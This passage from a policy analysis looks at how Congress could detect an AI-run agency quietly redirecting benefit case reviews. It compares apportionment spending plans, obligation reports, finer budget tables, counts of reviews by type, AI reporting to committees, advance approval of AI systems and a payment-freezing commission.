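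The notice clause works poorly for drift, because officials cannot give advance notice of a change they don't expect. If the drift moved money between PPAs, they might discover it only after the agency had broken the law, as the Secret Service did. If the drift stayed within one PPA, they might never discover it.

Employees would be an imperfect safeguard against drift. Each examiner would see a few more overpayment cases every month but might not realize that the same thing was happening across the country. Logs would be more useful, because a monthly count of each kind of review would show the change, and the officials who run the agency would have no reason to hide a change they had not chosen.

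When officials order the change, they can report it. Their instruction also has a date and an author, so an inspector general can find out who was responsible. But those officials may not want attention, and they control access to the logs. The loss of employees matters more in this case, because 300 examiners would have received the order and could have told someone else.

Drift and deliberate change can be hard to tell apart after a few months. Officials who notice the drift and like the result can choose to leave the system alone, which produces no new instruction, contract or movement of money. At a hearing, they could truthfully say they had never ordered a cut in underpayment reviews, even though the agency was doing 600,000 fewer of them than the year before.

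## What further records or rules would reveal such a shift?

When the Benefits Review Agency switched 600,000 of its AI reviews from underpayments to overpayments, no money moved, so the budget records did not change. A record could reveal the shift only if it broke down the money in more detail or counted the work itself. Congress and the public already receive a few records that nearly do this.

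### Published apportionments

OMB must post apportionments soon after approving them, so they are among the fastest public records of how an agency may use its money. But many would not show the redirected reviews. If OMB released the agency's $1 billion in four quarterly amounts, the file would look the same before and after the change.

Some apportionments now contain much more detail. OMB used to ask some agencies for separate spending plans before they committed their money. According to Protect Democracy, OMB began writing some of these plans into the apportionments' legally binding footnotes in 2025. If an account holds $510 million but the plan approves only $232 million, the agency can spend only $232 million. The website OpenOMB carries the plans.

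Suppose the plan for Case Review set aside $30 million for "reviews to find underpayments". The agency would need OMB to approve a new plan before it spent $18 million of that on reviews to find overpayments, and outsiders could compare the two versions. If the original plan listed the money only as "AI case reviews", the agency could make the change without going back to OMB.

Protect Democracy counted four practices in the fiscal 2026 files, and only two of them could tell a reader anything about the reviews.

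| What OMB did | Count | What it could show about the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a separate spending plan into an apportionment | 182 | The change itself, if the plan lists the two kinds of review separately |
| Used a binding footnote to enforce a policy | 219 | The reason for the change, if a president had ordered it |
| Withheld money on an "unallocated" line | 167 | Nothing, because an agency can't spend money on that line |
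| Apportioned an appropriation late | 164 | Nothing, because the delay affects only when the agency can spend |

The policy footnotes make executive orders binding on an agency's use of its funds. In 10 apportionments, for example, OMB applied such an order to grants that help homeless people. A federal court has struck down one of these footnotes. If a president ordered agencies to recover more overpayments and OMB put the order in a footnote, readers would at least know to ask what the Benefits Review Agency had stopped doing.

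Protect Democracy is an advocacy group that considers all four practices abuses. Its figures count documents rather than programs. Of the Education Department's 36 apportionments with spending plans, 15 are for one student aid account, because OMB approved new versions during the year. The administration regards apportionments as deliberative documents. It could defend the detailed plans by arguing that OMB has long apportioned money by purpose and that a president is responsible for how agencies use their discretion.

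The main objection to relying on these plans is that, besides informing the public, they give OMB more control over an agency. If a plan is detailed enough to reveal the redirected reviews, OMB could also use it to hold back money that Congress wanted the agency to spend. Congress could avoid this by requiring agencies to publish their plans without making the plans binding.

### Quarterly obligation reports

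The fiscal 2026 act for financial services and general government funds the Treasury Department and other agencies. Section 633 requires each agency to report its total obligations for each appropriation to the appropriations committees within 45 days of the end of each quarter, according to the explanatory statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*.

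These reports take little work to produce because agencies already track the same totals for OMB's monthly SF 133. A committee could use them to spot an agency that was spending too fast, as ICE did in 2025. But the Benefits Review Agency would report one total for its whole $1 billion account, without dividing it among the four PPAs, let alone between two kinds of review.

The same explanatory statement requires some reports that describe agency work more directly. Treasury must describe each project in its cybersecurity account at least 14 days before committing money to it. It must also report within 270 days on how much its sanctions, money-laundering and intelligence programs use AI. In a similar report, the Benefits Review Agency would probably have said that its AI looked for underpayments. If the agency changed the AI's instructions a month later, the report would be out of date,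 and nothing would require the agency to correct it.

Agencies may also ask the committees to accept a briefing instead of a written report. A briefing takes less time and lets staff ask questions, but it may leave next year's staff without a written record to compare with the agency's later work.

The act also requires agencies to submit accurate organizational charts with their baseline reports. These charts show bureaus, divisions and offices. Unless Congress also asked for each AI system and the official who controls its instructions, an AI-run agency's chart could be accurate and still omit the systems that do most of the work.

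### Finer tables

Even a one-dollar threshold would not have revealed the redirected reviews, because no money moved between PPAs. Congress would first have to list the two kinds of review as separate PPAs.

Suppose the table listed $30 million for the AI's underpayment reviews and $2 million for the few employees who already pursue overpayments. Under the Homeland Security rules, the agency could add only $200,000 to the overpayment line without notifying Congress. At $30 a review, that would pay for about 6,700 reviews, so the agency would have to notify Congress long before it had redirected 600,000 reviews to overpayments.

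Extending this treatment to the whole agency would add work and delay. If Congress divided the $1 billion account into 100 lines of $10 million, the agency would have to give notice and wait 30 days whenever it wanted to add more than $1 million to any line. Committee staff would have to read all those notices, including many about small changes that nobody disputes. The agency could also still change its work within a line, for example by continuing to look for underpayments but checking city residents instead of rural ones.

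If Congress wrote the finer table into law, the agency would need a new law, not just a notice, to spend the underpayment money on overpayments. This would be true even if a software fault had overpaid thousands of people.

### The case for more flexibility

The Defense Department and its supporters have been asking for less detailed control. In 2019 the Section 809 Panel, an advisory group on defense purchasing rules, recommended doubling the amounts that the department could move within its procurement and research accounts without prior approval. Its *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* argued that these thresholds had fallen to roughly half their 1960s level, measured against either inflation or the defense budget. Higher thresholds would reduce delays and let congressional staff concentrate on the largest programs.

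The size of the decline depends on the account and the starting year. The panel converted the old thresholds into the dollars of its own time.

| Account | Threshold when the panel wrote | 1963 threshold after inflation | 1982 threshold after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | $20 million | $40.4 million | $26.6 million |
| Research and development | $10 million | $16.2 million | $10.6 million |
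| Operation and maintenance | $15 million | $40.4 million | $26.6 million |

The procurement threshold had lost half its purchasing power since 1963. The research threshold had lost 38 percent over the same period but had barely changed since 1982. The operation and maintenance threshold had lost the most, yet defense officials complained about it less than about the other two, so a loss of purchasing power doesn't by itself show that a threshold is too low.

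The panel's figures also show that Congress raised the department's general transfer authority, its yearly allowance for moving money between accounts, from $950 million in 1986 to $4 billion in 2019, while the defense budget roughly doubled. In some years the department left more than $2 billion of the allowance unused.

The Army has more recently asked for freedom to move money among similar technologies. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wanted to combine the budget lines for electronic warfare, drones and defenses against drones, which made up about 1 percent of the Army's budget. Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026) reported that under the existing lines, the Army can't take money from one drone program to buy a different drone. If a better drone appears in March, the Army can't have planned for it in a budget it began drafting two years earlier.

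In January 2026, congressional negotiators refused to raise the notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million for procurement and to $25 million for research. They wrote that higher thresholds alone were unlikely to help, and that moving money during the year without enough oversight makes planning harder for programs and their suppliers. They also disputed the Pentagon's explanation for slow approvals, saying subcommittees spent much of their time waiting for the department to explain its requests (Federal News Network, *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda*, 2026).

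If the negotiators are right, improving the notices would save more time than reducing their number. But they were defending their own committees' power, and the department might reply that explaining thousands of small changes is itself a burden.

The negotiators approved all 13 of the Army's requests to merge budget lines. A merger can give an agency more freedom than a higher reprogramming threshold, because moving money between the old lines no longer counts as reprogramming. If Congress merged the Benefits Review Agency's Case Review and Payments PPAs, the agency could shift any amount between them without notice.

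### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

Congress had not settled this dispute for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026. A Congressional Research Service update on weapons funding reported that neither the defense policy bill nor the defense appropriations bill had passed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November. In December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed extending stopgap funding until March 19, 2027. It included full-year bills for military construction, veterans and the legislative branch, but not the main defense bill.

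The House's draft defense bill would tighten control by limiting general transfer authority to $3 billion, compared with $8.0 billion in fiscal 2025 (House Appropriations Committee, 2026). It would also give the tables that list Congress's project-level adjustments, including those in a classified annex, the same legal force as figures in the act itself.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds several budget and reporting requirements, which the committee says will get budget details to Congress sooner.

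The policy bills are more mixed. Lawmakers wanted faster purchasing but worried that the Pentagon had not used the flexibility it already had, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could enforce a reporting rule with the same penalty, which would pressure the officials responsible without cutting off money for the people their agency serves.

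Breaking Defense's *Army C2 to see more budget line consolidation in FY27* (2026) reported that an Army official predicted the fiscal 2027 budget would consolidate the lines for a new command-and-control system by 35 percent. The official said the Army was also discussing further mergers for 2028.

More detailed tables in the regular appropriations act would not show work that an agency paid for through budget reconciliation. The administration asked for $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion defense request through reconciliation, partly for AI and drones. The Defense Department's acting chief financial officer said this would give the department more flexibility over when to commit the money. The 2025 reconciliation law funded defense by broad purpose and by weapon, and Congress issued no explanatory statement connecting those sums to the normal budget lines.

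### Reporting the work itself

An activity report would show what an agency did with its money. For each PPA, it could give the number of tasks of each type, the computing the AI used and any important changes to the AI's instructions. The table compares the agency's original plan with two changes it could make without notice under current rules. In the first, the agency redirects 600,000 reviews. In the second, the price of a review falls by half and the agency uses the extra million reviews to pursue overpayments.

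| Measure for the year | Original plan | Reviews redirected | Price falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the contract | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| All AI reviews | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Underpayment reviews | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Overpayment reviews | 0 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Change in the AI's instructions | None | Yes | Yes |

Only the count of reviews by type shows the size of both changes. The total number of reviews would not show the first change, and the number of underpayment reviews would not show the second. The amount of computing used is a weaker measure. In the first case, it would stay the same if both kinds of review took equal effort. In the second, it would double if each review needed as much computing as before, but not if the price fell because a newer model needed half as much computing.

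A log of instructions would reveal a change that officials ordered but not gradual drift. The count of reviews by type would reveal both. Suppose Congress required notice when any type's share of all reviews rose or fell by 10 percentage points. If the AI shifted 5 percent of its reviews to overpayments each month, the agency would have to report the drift after two months instead of discovering it at the end of the year, if at all.

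Congress would have to accept a prompt report after the fact instead of advance notice. That arrangement doesn't fit well with the Antideficiency Act's strict rules about unavailable money.

Existing counts of AI uses, such as the one from the Department of Veterans Affairs, don't show how much work the AI does in each use. The Benefits Review Agency's case reviews would probably count as one use both before and after the change.

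Congress already has one model for a rule that covers changes in work. Section 8009 of the House's draft defense bill would require 30 days' notice before the Pentagon could use the act's money to "initiate, or materially modify the scope of" a special access program, which is a classified program with extra limits on who may know about it. The rule has no dollar threshold. A similar rule could require the Benefits Review Agency to report a material change in what its AI looks for.

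It is hard to decide which edits to an AI system's instructions are material. Engineers might revise the instructions several times a day, mostly to fix small errors. Requiring a notice for every edit would make an important one hard to find, but if only material edits required notice, the agency would make the first judgment about which ones qualified, as it does now about whether a function is new. Publishing the instructions could also help people cheat, because they would learn which errors the AI checks for. To avoid this, the agency could give the full text to the committees and its inspector general and publish only the counts.

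An agency could also choose misleading categories, such as by labeling every case an "accuracy review". Congress could prevent this by naming the categories itself, and auditors could check the counts with little work. If the agency reported that all its reviews concerned underpayments when 60 percent did not, an inspector general who opened 10 at random would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding nothing but underpayment reviews. The inspector general would need access to the complete set of reviews, because a sample chosen by the agency would prove very little.

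### Could the AI report to Congress itself?

In a research agenda published by Lawfare, legal scholars ask whether government AI could send real-time updates to designated committees or alert Congress when it detects wrongdoing. They present these as research questions rather than finished designs.

For the Benefits Review Agency, the simplest such record would be a weekly count of each kind of review, sent to the committees without passing through the agency's leaders. It would work well against drift because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. It could also partly replace the check the agency lost with its examiners, any of whom could have contacted Congress.

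Asking the AI to judge when something is wrong would be much harder. Redirecting the reviews was probably legal, so a system that reported only violations of law would not report it. If the system instead reported anything Congress might dislike, it would have to guess what Congress wanted, and members of Congress disagree with one another.

Officials who intended to hide a change might also alter the reporting system. The scholars raise another possibility, an AI that audits the agency's AI without revealing sensitive information. If GAO ran the auditing system, it could read every case file but publish only the number of reviews of each type, keeping beneficiaries' records private. The agency would have to let GAO connect the system and ensure that the files weren't changed before the system read them. The executive branch might resist, arguing that direct reporting would expose confidential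 discussions or let Congress manage the agency's daily work.

### Approving AI systems in advance

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress control certain government AI systems before agencies start to use them. The Senate already has the power to confirm senior officials. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system did the work of a whole department, its design could matter as much as the choice of the department's head, so Congress should have a say in it too.

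Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", in which the government could not use AI without specific permission. These might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Congress would allow development and testing in advance, along with low-risk types of AI, such as systems built for one narrow task.

To use any other system for a protected purpose, the president would send Congress a description of it, with test results, safeguards, permitted users and permitted changes. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law approving the system. Requiring a law avoids the flaw the Supreme Court found in *INS v. Chadha*, because a committee would not decide alone. Employees who willfully broke the rule, and vendors who willfully helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties.

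The list of permitted changes is most relevant to the Benefits Review Agency. An approval law could let the agency fix security problems and improve the system's screens but bar it from using the system for anything except underpayment reviews. Switching the reviews to overpayments would then be illegal until Congress changed the law, even though no money moved.

The proposal might not cover the agency. O'Keefe says that Congress could exempt the work of many agencies entirely, and checking benefits is not among the suggested protected uses. The agency would find it harder to claim an exemption if its AI also decided whom to refer for prosecution for fraud. One of O'Keefe's examples is a system that combines the government's data to find possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. A government could use it to investigate opponents and ignore allies. As in the benefit reviews, officials could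 change whom the system investigated without changing the number of cases or the cost.

O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that a gridlocked Congress can't handle more technical decisions. Gridlock is a bigger problem for O'Keefe's proposal than for the notice rules, which let an agency proceed if Congress does nothing. Under the proposal, inaction would block an AI system, even one that might find money owed to thousands of people. Congress has been late passing even defense bills, which is a reason to doubt that it could approve AI systems quickly.

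O'Keefe answers that it is hard to imagine the transformation of the executive branch going well without more aggressive congressional oversight, and that Congress has made detailed decisions before. Early Congresses set exact troop numbers and even daily rations. O'Keefe would create a congressional AI office to help members understand the technology, with separate majority and minority staff and some shared nonpartisan staff. The case for advance approval is strongest where a later remedy would come too late, as with wrongful prosecution. For benefit reviews, a count by type would probably give Congress most of the protection it needs.

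### An official who could stop the payment

These rules work only if the agency obeys them. Thomas proposes giving a new Comptroller Commission the power to freeze payments that violate appropriations law. An official held this power for most of the government's history. In the 1930s, Comptroller General John McCarl stopped President Roosevelt from spending $15 million of drought relief on planting trees to prevent dust storms.

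The comptroller general lost that power after *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that an official whom only Congress could remove could not exercise executive power. Thomas would therefore put the commission in the executive branch. The president would appoint members from both parties, the Senate would confirm them, and Congress could remove them only by impeachment. The commission would have direct access to the federal payment system and would countersign the warrants that release money from the Treasury.

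A president might undermine the commission by firing commissioners who refused a payment. Thomas thought the Supreme Court might soon let presidents remove every agency head at will, and designed a backup that would require the commissioners' unanimous approval for every apportionment. After a firing, agencies would therefore run out of newly released money within about a quarter unless the Senate confirmed a replacement. This would discourage firings, but it would also let one stubborn commissioner threaten to shut down the government. Thomas expects the commission to approve almost all apportionments routinely.

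The commission would enforce Congress's instructions as written, without adding its own policy views. It would have no reason to stop the Benefits Review Agency from redirecting its reviews, because the lump sum covers both kinds. It could act only if the law reserved the $30 million for underpayment reviews. Even then, the contractor's invoice would show only a total of 1 million completed reviews, so the commission would need a count by type to know how much of the bill to refuse.
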